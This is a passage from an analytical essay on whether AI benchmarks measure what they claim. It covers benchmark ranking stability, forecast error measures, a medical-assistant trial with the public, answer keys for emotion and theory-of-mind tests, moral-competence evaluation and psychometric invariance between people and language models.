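Hardt's remedy is to prepare every model equally. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and trained a copy of each on the training examples of each of 24 benchmarks before testing it on that benchmark. They measured agreement between two rankings by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 for the models as released to 0.76 after equal training, which means agreement rose from about 76% of model pairs to about 88%. For the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement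 for the same two benchmarks with a method that needs no training examples.

These figures probably overstate the agreement among close competitors. The smallest of the 61 models has 70 million parameters, and almost any test would rank it below one with 14 billion. The stable rankings also concern what Zhang and colleagues call potential, meaning how well a model does after further training. A company that plans to adapt a model needs to know its potential. An insurer that will use a model without further training should prefer the better-prepared one, as long as the preparation also helps with the insurer's claims. Zhang and colleagues agree that testing models as released remains useful for this purpose.

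Equal preparation also makes it harder to tell capacities apart. After models were prepared equally, mathematics benchmarks agreed with medical ones (0.77) about as well as language-understanding benchmarks agreed with one another (0.75). This agreement is useful to someone who wants a single ranking, but by Campbell and Fiske's standard it is poor evidence that the benchmarks measure different things.

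Hardt's next concern is combining many tasks into one ranking. In an invented example, a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks.

| | A and B only | After C and D join |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Task 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Task 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |
| Average place of A | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Average place of B | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Model A ranks first until two weaker models are added to the comparison, and then model B ranks first, although neither A nor B has changed. Voting systems have the same problem, and Hardt argues that it gets worse as the tasks become more diverse.

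Researchers are running out of people who can grade the best models' work. Using models as graders instead introduces biases, which statistical methods can correct with some human-checked answers. But when the graded model is at least as good as the grader, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

### When the lowest error is not the most useful

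A stable ranking can still rank models by the wrong thing. WeatherBench compares models that forecast global weather. In 2023 a neural network called GraphCast became the first machine learning model to beat a leading operational forecasting system on several of the benchmark's main measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka find the benchmark well made in most respects. Its designers used meteorological theory to choose the forecasting tasks, and the test data change every year, which makes it hard to tune models to them. But Freiesleben and Zezulka question whether low error shows that a model is useful.

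Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, with equal probability, and bring winds of 100 km/h to that town and 20 km/h to the other. A forecast of 60 km/h for both towns is off by 40 in each, for a squared error of 1,600. A forecast of 100 km/h for one town and 20 km/h for the other is exactly right half the time and off by 80 in both towns the other half, for an average squared error of 3,200. The 60 km/h forecast has half the error, but a harbour that closes only when the forecast exceeds 90 km/h would stay open even if the storm hit it. GraphCast's forecasts often become blurry at longer ranges, where hedging of this kind lowers the average error.

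Average error also counts overestimates and underestimates equally. A grid operator who expects too much sunshine may have too little backup power ready and face a blackout, while one who expects too little has a temporary surplus. Operators also need to know how uncertain a forecast is, which GraphCast's output does not include. WeatherBench lets users define their own measures, so an operator could penalise overestimates of sunshine more heavily. The resulting ranking would suit that operator but might not suit a harbour.

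### Good scores, poor results with patients

Researchers can test directly whether a score forecasts results in use. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did so in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as the sudden onset of a severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each consulted one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. Each group gave 600 responses.

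| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with access to a model chose the right response about as often as the control group, but they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

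Much of the loss happened in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of them, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. People then failed to pick out the good suggestions, since only about a third of the conditions the models mentioned were correct. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

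Bean and colleagues compared these results with scores on MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams, using 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Tests with simulated patients, played by another language model, predicted people's results little better. Their results were only weakly related to people's choices of response and unrelated to whether people named relevant conditions.

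The comparison with MedQA is limited because it includes only three models, too few to show whether models with higher scores help people more. Its 30 data points mostly concern whether a model's score on questions about a condition, such as gallstones, forecasts how its users fare with that condition. Some of these scores are also very noisy, which would weaken any correlation. Only six questions were about tinnitus, so a score of 80% on them would have a standard error of 16 percentage points. The large gap between how models perform alone and how people perform when using them does not depend on this comparison.

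The trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users will do better. The question became more pressing in January 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that errors are not equally harmful here either, because overly relaxed advice can delay life-saving treatment, while overly cautious advice mainly adds to the demand for care.

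### When conditions change

All of this is consistent with the modest view, because the trial applied the view's own standard and MedQA failed it. A hospital could test several models with real users and choose the one whose users did best, without any theory of medical reasoning. But someone still has to decide what counts as doing best, and measure it. METR's maintainers disagreed about which code was good enough to merge, and a supervisor's rating of a mechanic may partly reflect how well the two get on. A criterion can therefore raise the same questions about validity as the test. The criterion also has to lie outside the tests, so Zhu's success in predicting one benchmark from eleven others is little evidence of how well benchmarks predict results at work.

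If we don't know why a forecast works, we can't tell when it will stop working. Suppose the insurer's best model relies on a phrase that staff add to suspicious claims. The model ranks first both on a benchmark of old claims and in daily use, so the benchmark has excellent criterion validity. If the insurer then redesigns its forms and the phrase disappears, the model may become the worst of the five. An explanation of how the model sorted claims would have revealed this weakness, which the scores could not.

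The AI system itself is one of the conditions that change most often. The medical trial was published about 16 months after its last participant finished, and developers had released newer models by then. To apply evidence about last year's models to this year's, a buyer has to assume that the new ones succeed and fail for similar reasons. The buyer can't defend that assumption without some idea of what those reasons are, and the modest view was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

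## Where the right answers come from in tests of social understanding

Tests of social understanding include questions whose answers can't be checked. Nobody can find out what a stranger in an old magazine photograph was feeling, and people disagree about when it is right to lie to a friend. The tests still need answer keys, and test makers have taken them from at least five sources. A model's agreement with each source is evidence of something different.

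### Five kinds of answer key

The simplest way to establish a right answer is to write a story that determines it. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally will look in the basket when she returns because, in the story, she doesn't see the marble move. *Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most theory-of-mind tests for language models use stories like this, in which a character's belief differs from the facts. A correct answer shows that the test-taker can work out what follows from the story and a few unstated assumptions, such as that Sally isn't watching through the window. It shows less about how well the test-taker understands real people, because no writer has decided what they saw. The paper adds that these stories are about beliefs and leave out feelings, although psychologists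 usually count both as part of theory of mind.

Another method is to ask many people the question and count their most common answer as correct. According to *QEPro*, which presents a test for French managers, this is the most widely used way to score tests of emotional intelligence. A high score on such a test shows that the test-taker answers as most people do.

Experts can supply the answer key instead. On the MSCEIT, a well-known test of emotional intelligence, an answer earned credit in proportion to the share of experts who had chosen it, so one chosen by 81% of them earned 0.81 of a point. But if experts only vote, the key still reflects which answers are popular, though in a smaller and better-qualified group. *Trait and Ability Emotional Intelligence and Its Impact on Sports Performance* reports that, for the German version, scores under the expert key and the general public's key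 correlate at 0.89 to 0.99.

Experts can derive the answer key from a theory instead of voting on it. The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding takes its answers from one theory of how people's appraisals of a situation produce emotions. Such a theory might hold that people feel sad about a loss they can't undo and angry about one they blame on somebody. A high score shows that the test-taker predicts the same emotions as the theory, but it is evidence of understanding people only to the extent that the theory is right. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, object that not everyone will accept a given theory and that even good theories fit the evidence imperfectly. For their revised test, they gave eight psychologists manuals of research findings and had them score the answers to 159 items and discuss their disagreements. They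 dropped items that had no clear answer.

Some questions have no right answer until someone specifies a goal. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* gives the example of an employee who suppresses anger at a supervisor's criticism. This may work well for staying on good terms with the supervisor but poorly for protecting the employee's self-esteem. The MSCEIT 2 scenarios avoid this problem by naming the emotional outcome the response should achieve.

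The right answers can also come from the person whose thoughts and feelings are being judged. The psychologist William Ickes filmed pairs of people talking, then had each of them watch the recording and stop it wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling. The other person then tried to infer what it had been. Doing well on this test shows that someone can tell what another person will report, which is closer to reading minds than agreeing with onlookers is. But people misremember their feelings and keep some of them to themselves, and judges still have to decide whether "annoyed" matches "a bit fed up". Mayer and colleagues list this as a method of scoring emotional intelligence that was discarded because it suits only some questions and because some people's reactions are unusual.

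Finally, a person's later behaviour can confirm or refute a prediction. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a distinction that Riemer and colleagues drew between "literal" theory of mind, which is predicting behaviour from stated beliefs, and "functional" theory of mind, which is adapting to a partner. Riemer's team had language models play repeated games such as rock, paper, scissors. The partner's next move shows whether a model predicted it correctly, and the model's winnings show whether it used the prediction. Neither shows what the partner was thinking, since a player who chooses rock may expect scissors or may always choose rock.

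### How to beat people at agreeing with people

Suppose 100 people take an emotion-recognition test with two options per item. On every item, 60 of them choose A, and the test makers count A as correct. The people's average score is therefore 60%, while a system that always gives the majority answer scores 100%. These scores are consistent with the system reading emotions better than people do, but it could also have got its answers from a table of survey results, without tracking anyone's mental state.

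The system's score would also look superhuman. If a person had an independent 60% chance of getting each of 36 items right, their chance of a perfect score would be 0.6³⁶, or about one in 100 million.

With this kind of key, people can lose marks for being perceptive. Suppose the person described actually felt B on a quarter of the items. Someone who always recognised the true feeling would score 75%, while the majority predictor would score 100%. Proportional credit, as in the MSCEIT, narrows the gap between the predictor and the average person. The predictor would score 0.60 per item and the average person 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. But the majority answer still gets the most credit on every item, so nobody can score higher than the predictor.

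A majority vote can produce a reliable answer key when each rater is right more often than not and the raters' errors are independent. If 225 raters each have an independent 60% chance of recognising the true feeling, and there are only two options, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. A system that predicted this majority would be an excellent judge of feelings, whatever its method. But raters who share a mistaken idea of what a furrowed brow means will err together, and adding more of them does not help. Checking for such a shared mistake requires another source of answers, such as the report of the person with the furrowed brow. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may well pick up people's shared mistakes along with their insights.

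### The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

The Eyes Test is the best-studied test with a key of this sort. Each of its 36 black-and-white photographs comes with a choice of four words for mental states. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) describes how the test's makers arrived at the answers. They took the photographs from magazines, wrote the words themselves and tried them out on small groups. Then 225 people answered 40 candidate items. The makers kept an item if at least half of these people chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose any one of the others, regardless of what the person in the photograph had felt.

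Researchers have since used the test in more than 1,500 studies and at least 39 languages. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed nine sets of results from English-speaking countries, each covering 558 to 9,267 people. Average scores ranged from 24.5 to 27.7 out of 36, so a system that had only learned the original majority's choices would beat the average person by at least eight points.

The majority answer changes from sample to sample. In seven of the nine datasets, at least one item no longer met the original criteria. In a Chinese study, more than 60% of people chose a word scored as wrong for one photograph, and fewer than 30% chose the keyed answer. The researchers therefore changed the key, though nobody knows which majority, if either, was right about the face.

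Right answers also depend heavily on the four words offered with each photograph. When people described the photographs in their own words, fewer than 10% of the descriptions meant roughly the same as the keyed answer, and only about 40% agreed with it on whether the state was positive, negative or neutral. *A multi-site psychometric evaluation of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* (2026) found that people did better if they already knew the words. In a quarter of the trials, people rated one of the wrong words as fitting about as well as the keyed answer.

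If all the items depend on one ability, people who do well on some of them should tend to do well on the rest. Internal consistency is the degree to which this happens. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha and want a value of at least 0.70. For a test with k items whose average correlation with one another is r̄, the standardised form is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

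An alpha of 0.70 is not a demanding standard for a long test. With 36 items, it requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.06. The Eyes Test often falls below this standard. In the nine datasets, alpha ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 and was below 0.70 in three. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* quotes figures from an earlier review of 1,461 studies, which found values from 0.17 to 0.96, 57.9% of them below 0.70. *Sty in the Mind's Eye* (Kittel, Olderbak and Wilhelm, 2021) pooled 61 studies and found an acceptable average of 0.73, but the values varied widely between samples.

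Users of the test add up the correct answers, which makes sense only if one ability accounts for most of the correlation among the items. Higgins and colleagues found that a single factor fitted poorly in all nine datasets. On one standard index of fit, the values ranged from 0.46 to 0.86, below the usual minimum of 0.95. Other indices looked acceptable in most datasets, but they are easier to satisfy when items correlate as weakly as these do. Using separate factors for positive, negative and neutral expressions barely improved the fit.

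The structure can also differ between groups, as it did between ethnic and linguistic groups in South African research cited in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, 2024). That difference is evidence against measurement invariance, the condition that the same score means the same level of the construct in every group. Without invariance, a difference between two groups' average scores may come from the test rather than from a difference in social ability.

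After correcting for random error, Kittel and colleagues also found that Eyes Test scores correlated 0.48 with tests of emotion perception, 0.39 with other theory-of-mind tests and 0.32 with vocabulary. They conclude that the test measures emotion perception more than theory of mind. But the difference between 0.48 and 0.39 is modest, and some of it may arise because tests of emotion perception, like the Eyes Test, often use photographs of faces.

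Murphy and Hall defended the test in 2024. According to Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes*, they argued that the critics had confused poor reporting with poor validity and had given too much weight to internal structure and too little to how scores relate to other things. The first objection is fair against a count of studies that report no evidence, but it doesn't apply to the reanalysis of nine datasets, which used the raw answers. On the second, there is some evidence in the test's favour. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites a correlation of 0.49 with a test in which people interpret a short story, and adds that the Eyes Test, unlike most theory-of-mind tests, is hard enough to distinguish between healthy adults. A correlation of that size makes it unlikely that the scores are mere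 noise, but it doesn't show that they reflect theory of mind, because vocabulary would help on both tests.

### When raters disagree

An answer key set by majority vote counts every other answer as a mistake. Researchers can now examine that assumption for emotion labels because some publish every rater's answers. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) studied three readers who labelled 1,677 sentence-sized pieces of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, using up to three of eight emotions for each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, so low that the labels would be unusable by conventional standards.

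Those figures reflect several things. Certain pairs of emotions recurred as alternative readings of the same passage, which suggests that the passage supports both. The readers also differed in which emotions they would combine. One reader named an emotion for only 184 of the passages, so some of the apparent disagreement came from blanks. In another dataset, raters had scored the strength of each emotion from 0 to 3, so Öhman and colleagues could separate disagreement about whether an emotion was present from disagreement about how strong it was. They point out that these patterns in the records do not establish why anyone chose a label. Still, random carelessness would not keep producing the same pairs.

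Disagreement is just as common in tests built for AI systems. For *AttuneBench* (2026), three people tagged the emotions in the same conversations. On average, any two of them shared only 22.5% of the tags that either one used. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) had people relabel samples from two dialogue benchmarks, found no clear consensus on many lines, and questioned whether it is valid to give each line a single correct emotion.

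One remedy is to score a system's probabilities against the raters' votes. Take the item on which 60% of people chose A and 40% chose B. A system that gives A a probability of 100% has misplaced 40 percentage points, while one that answers 60/40 has misplaced none. A majority key would mark both correct. In the Learning with Disagreements research competitions, entrants predict either the spread of votes or the answers of individual raters. The scoring method affects which system wins. Öhman and Koufakou found that models trained on single labels can do better when the test counts correct labels, while models trained on vote shares produce probabilities closer to the spread of human answers. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark of what speakers mean beyond their literal words, uses a majority key for convenience but includes all the individual answers so that others can rescore it.

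A simpler remedy is to report results separately for each level of agreement among the raters. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. An AI judge giving yes-or-no ratings matched the most common label 93% of the time when all five agreed, and 75.5% of the time when only two did. A system can therefore score lower on one benchmark than on another simply because raters disagreed about more of the items in the first benchmark.

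When a test is scored against the share of votes each answer received, a system that always predicts the majority answer no longer gets a perfect score. But the votes still come from onlookers, so a system could reproduce a 60/40 split exactly without any information about which answer is true of the person being judged.

### What someone ought to do

For moral questions, there may be no hidden fact that the raters could have missed, though philosophers dispute this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared a model's verdicts with reference answers, such as crowd votes or expert judgments, and only 10 checked whether a verdict was reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues argue that when reasonable people disagree, there is often no single correct answer to compare a verdict with.

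Scoring for reasonableness means accepting several verdicts and rejecting those outside certain bounds. Someone still has to set the bounds, but they are easier to defend than a single right answer, because people who disagree about whether to tell a dying friend a painful truth can agree that it would be wrong to mock her.

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in a roadmap published in *Nature*, want evaluators to test for moral competence as well as moral performance. Moral performance is producing appropriate answers, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. One way to test for competence is to change a single detail at a time. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one co-author's university, gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but not when the lie protects a surprise party. A competent system should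 change its verdict when the party is added, but not when the lie is moved from Monday to Tuesday. Evaluators must still decide which details matter, but people who disagree about verdicts may agree about that. The details also need to be hard to spot. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, found that models outperformed non-expert people on standard moral vignettes, but that several did worse when the relevant features were buried in other information.

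*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions instead of a human baseline. This avoids choosing between moral views. But a system could apply an appalling principle with perfect consistency, so structural conditions alone can't be enough.

Instead of verdicts, the benchmark *MoReBench* (2025) uses rubrics, written by philosophers, that list what a good analysis of each dilemma should contain. An AI judge checks a model's answer against them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of the rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule about how general they should be. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the scores of the same answers by 18.4 points on average, so a good part of the models' apparent weakness came from how the rubrics were worded.

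Zhu and Lazar then asked models to write the checklists, as the philosophers had. The checklists from three leading models covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are considerably better at moral reasoning than their benchmark scores had indicated. But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7%, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.6%. Since the measure rates these two models about equally, it probably depends mostly on listing common considerations. Zhu and Lazar agree that organising those considerations into a sound answer is a different skill.

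### Checking a measure without a better one

All of these keys have a problem much older than AI. To check a measure, researchers have to compare its readings with the quantity itself, but if they already had access to the quantity, they would hardly need the measure. Philosophers call this the coordination problem. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, studied how physicists dealt with it.

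Suppose physicists want to know a temperature X but can observe only the height Y of a column of liquid. They need the function f in X = f(Y). They can't find it by plotting heights against temperatures, because they have no way to measure temperature yet. They also can't choose a function arbitrarily, because different thermometers would then give different readings. If they mark the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100 on a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer, and divide both scales evenly, the readings differ between those points. Each thermometer would be right if its liquid expanded evenly with temperature.

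Chang answers that physicists did not need a perfect starting point. They began with touch, as in Cronbach and Meehl's example, and moved on to thermoscopes, which have no numbers and show only whether one thing is warmer than another. With thermoscopes they could confirm that water boils at a nearly constant temperature, which gave them a fixed point for a numbered scale. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. He assumed only that a body has one temperature at a time, so thermometers of a sound type must agree. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well. Physicists later used the theory of heat to define temperature independently of any particular substance, and used that definition to correct the air thermometer.

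Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Each stage relies on the one before it but can also correct it. Thermometers, for example, showed that touch can mislead, as when the same water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one.

Researchers who study social understanding can also start from everyday judgments, since people judge one another well enough to get through most days. Self-reports, onlookers' judgments and later behaviour provide partly independent checks on these judgments. But improving them through repeated checking also requires stable regularities, which are more plausible for some mental states than for others.

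Questions about what someone believes probably have right answers when the belief is about a simple fact. An experimenter can control whether a person sees an object move, ask where they think it is, and watch where they look for it. The person's answer and the place they search usually match what they saw, so cases like this could serve as reference points.

Regnault's assumption that a quantity has only one value at a time may not hold for emotions. A person can be sad and relieved at once, so two tests that give different answers can both be right. Possible fixed points exist, such as the eight photographs in the Eyes Test for which more than 75% of people chose the word scored as correct in all nine datasets, but those samples were mostly white and English-speaking. Unlike mercury in a thermometer, people also change their behaviour when they learn how others interpret it. Job applicants,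 for example, practise looking confident.

Iteration may still succeed. Early thermometry was untidy too. Chang describes how the boiling point of water varied with the vessel and the air dissolved in the water until physicists learned to control those conditions. Psychologists might find steadier relations for something narrower than "reading minds", such as recognising fear at a sudden threat. It is harder to see how iteration would work for moral judgment. People can adjust their principles and their verdicts on particular cases until the two fit, but those who start from different verdicts may end up with different, coherent systems.

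The MSCEIT's makers went through what looks like a few rounds of iteration, taking the right answers first from the public's votes, then from experts' votes, and then from experts who consulted research and argued with one another. But when those experts could not agree about an item, the makers dropped it. Regnault, by contrast, kept the temperatures at which mercury thermometers disagreed and stopped relying on mercury. Dropping contested items leaves a key that the experts agree on, but it may also remove the situations in which other people are hardest to understand.

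## Giving theory-of-mind tests made for people to language models

Stories like Sally and Anne's, in which a character has a false belief, avoid most of the trouble with answer keys, but they leave open what a right answer shows when the test-taker is a language model. Psychologists wrote these stories to find out when children develop theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. People who conclude from such tests that a language model has this ability rely on a short argument:

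1. The test measures theory of mind in people.
2. The model passes the test.
3. Therefore, the model has theory of mind.

The conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that a pass means the same for a language model as for a person.

### The false-belief task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested children aged 3 to 9 with a false-belief story in the early 1980s. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, give a version of it:

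1. Maxi and his mother store chocolate in the blue cupboard.
2. Maxi leaves for the playground.
3. His mother takes the chocolate, eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard.
4. Maxi comes home, and the experimenter asks the child where he will look for the chocolate.

The right answer is the blue cupboard, since Maxi did not see the chocolate being moved. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to it, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. If the youngest children had been guessing between two cupboards, about half would have been right, so they were probably pointing to where the chocolate really was. A pass is informative because a child who can't separate Maxi's belief from the facts tends to choose the wrong cupboard.

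In another version, the child discovers that a crayon box holds sweets, then says what someone who has not looked inside will think it holds. Testers often also ask what is really in the box, to check that the child has followed.

The first premise has reasonable support. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite studies, all done with people, in which children scored about the same when they took such tests twice, and in which scores correlated with social skills such as detecting lies.

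### The missing premise

The premise that would complete the argument is measurement invariance, which the Eyes Test may lack between groups of people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take their definition from the psychometrician William Meredith. Let X be an answer, θ the test-taker's level of the construct and g the group. Then for every answer x and every level θ,

$$P(X = x \mid \theta,\ g = \text{model}) = P(X = x \mid \theta,\ g = \text{person})$$

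A model and a person with the same level of theory of mind must have the same chance of giving each answer.

How much a pass on a theory-of-mind test shows depends on how often test-takers without theory of mind also pass. In a made-up example, suppose that 90% of children with theory of mind pass a test and 5% of those without it do. If the probability that a child has the ability was 50% before the test, a pass raises it to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%. Now suppose that 90% of models with theory of mind would pass, but so would 80% of models without it. A pass then raises the probability from 50% to only about 53%.

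We can conclude from a passing score that a model has some theory of mind if we assume only that models without it rarely pass. To claim that a model has the theory of mind of a six-year-old, we must make the stronger assumption that equal scores reflect equal levels of ability in models and children.

Even the weaker assumption is doubtful. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the Maxi story and its answer are so common online that they are probably in most models' training data, whereas a four-year-old has not read any developmental psychology. Models may also use different shortcuts from children. A model can solve every story like Maxi's by naming the place where the object isn't. Young children tend to name the place where it is, but a system trained on many such stories could easily learn to name the other one.

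The usual control questions don't help much, because psychologists designed them for children. Asking where the chocolate really is helps identify a child who has forgotten the story or was not listening. A language model can look back at the whole story, and its answer doesn't show whether it memorised the plot in training.

### The case for tests built for AI

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot had died.

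They illustrate the problem with a personality questionnaire. One way to check for invariance is to compare an item's loading, which is how strongly answers to it depend on the trait, between the two groups. If the loadings differ, the item reflects the trait more strongly in one group. Even if the loadings are equal, one group may score higher on the item at the same level of the trait.

In a sample of 470 people, the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%. Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items from the analysis because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

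This evidence is weaker than it looks because all 100 runs came from one model. If GPT-4 has a fixed level of open-mindedness, the trait does not vary between runs, and even a perfect item would have a low loading. The same problem arises in Borsboom's example when a metre stick is used to measure rods of equal length. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but they do not compare many models.

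They discuss an opposing view, Hardt's defence of benchmarks as ranking devices, and largely accept it because models can be ranked without sharing a trait with people. A stronger objection to their argument is that a personality questionnaire differs from a test of ability. Agreeing that you are inventive is neither right nor wrong, so the answer gets its meaning from how people's answers to different items correlate. A theory-of-mind question has a right answer, such as that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, and it is the same for a model as for a child. If theory of mind is the ability to work out such answers, a model that does so in enough new and varied stories has it, even if nobody has shown that its answers correlate in the way children's do.

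That reply seems to be a good answer to a general ban on giving models tests made for people. But it depends on the stories being varied enough, and 40 variations on the Maxi story are not varied enough if one shortcut solves them all.

Tests calibrated only on models would also have difficulties. Sühr and colleagues require that a claim about a trait with a human counterpart fit what researchers know about that trait in people, so researchers could not call a new test a measure of "theory of mind" without showing this fit. They also leave open which population of models such a test should be calibrated on. Most researchers who have tested language models for theory of mind have kept the stories from the human tests, and some have added controls for shortcuts that models might use.

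### Early passes and failures

The results up to 2024 come from models that developers have since replaced. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks at the level of nine-year-olds. In one story, Sam finds a bag that contains popcorn but is labelled "chocolate", and she cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of 99% to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of".

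Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks for the version that Kosinski published in 2024. Kosinski gave the tasks to 11 models. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes as comparable to the performance of six-year-olds.

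*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) made eight small changes to two of Kosinski's stories, such as making Sam's bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. It got all eight altered stories wrong when asked what the character believed. On a second question, about what Sam loves eating, it favoured popcorn in the transparent version, unless the prompt had a double space before one of the sentences.

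Ullman compares this to a machine that gets 100 easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is over 99%, but it has not learned to multiply. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had selected two of the 40 tasks and designed eight scenarios that the model failed. Eight hand-picked failures cannot show how often a model fails, but they are evidence against the claim that its successes came from a general grasp of what people can know.

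Kosinski had also argued that either the tests are valid and language models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists need to reconsider the tests. Ullman rejects both options. Ullman argues that people judging other minds can consider how a system probably produces its answers, so they can accept a test as valid for people and still doubt that a machine that passes it has theory of mind. In psychometric terms, Ullman denies measurement invariance between people and models.

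In a later, more systematic study, Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested the transparent-container alteration on a larger set of stories, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered correctly only 18.8% of the time. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) note in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* that Kosinski had reported 90% for GPT-4 on unaltered stories.

James Strachan and colleagues gave a set of established tests to people and models in 2024. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony and other non-literal language, but that critics suspected it had seen the tests in training. On *ToMBench* (2024), which uses items written from scratch, GPT-4 beat people on false-belief stories but scored about 10 points below them overall, so a false-belief score was a poor summary of the wider ability.

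### Reasoning models and rewritten alterations

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, released in January 2026, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested four of these models: Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. They wrote new stories for each of Ullman's alterations because the models might have seen the originals in training. A response earned a full mark if both the answer and the reasoning were right, and half a mark if the reasoning came close or the model corrected itself when asked to explain. Each average below covers one alteration and rests on only eight answers, two from each model.

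| Alteration | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong belief (Ullman) | Reasoning models' average mark on new stories (de Haan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The mislabelled container is transparent | 95% | 0.94 |
| The character cannot read | 98% | 0.81 |
| A trusted friend has said what is inside | 97% | 0.94 |
| The character filled and labelled the container | 87% | 0.88 |
| The object moves between transparent containers | 94% | 0.13 |
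| The object is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0.00 |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 97% | 1.00 |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 99% | Not reported |

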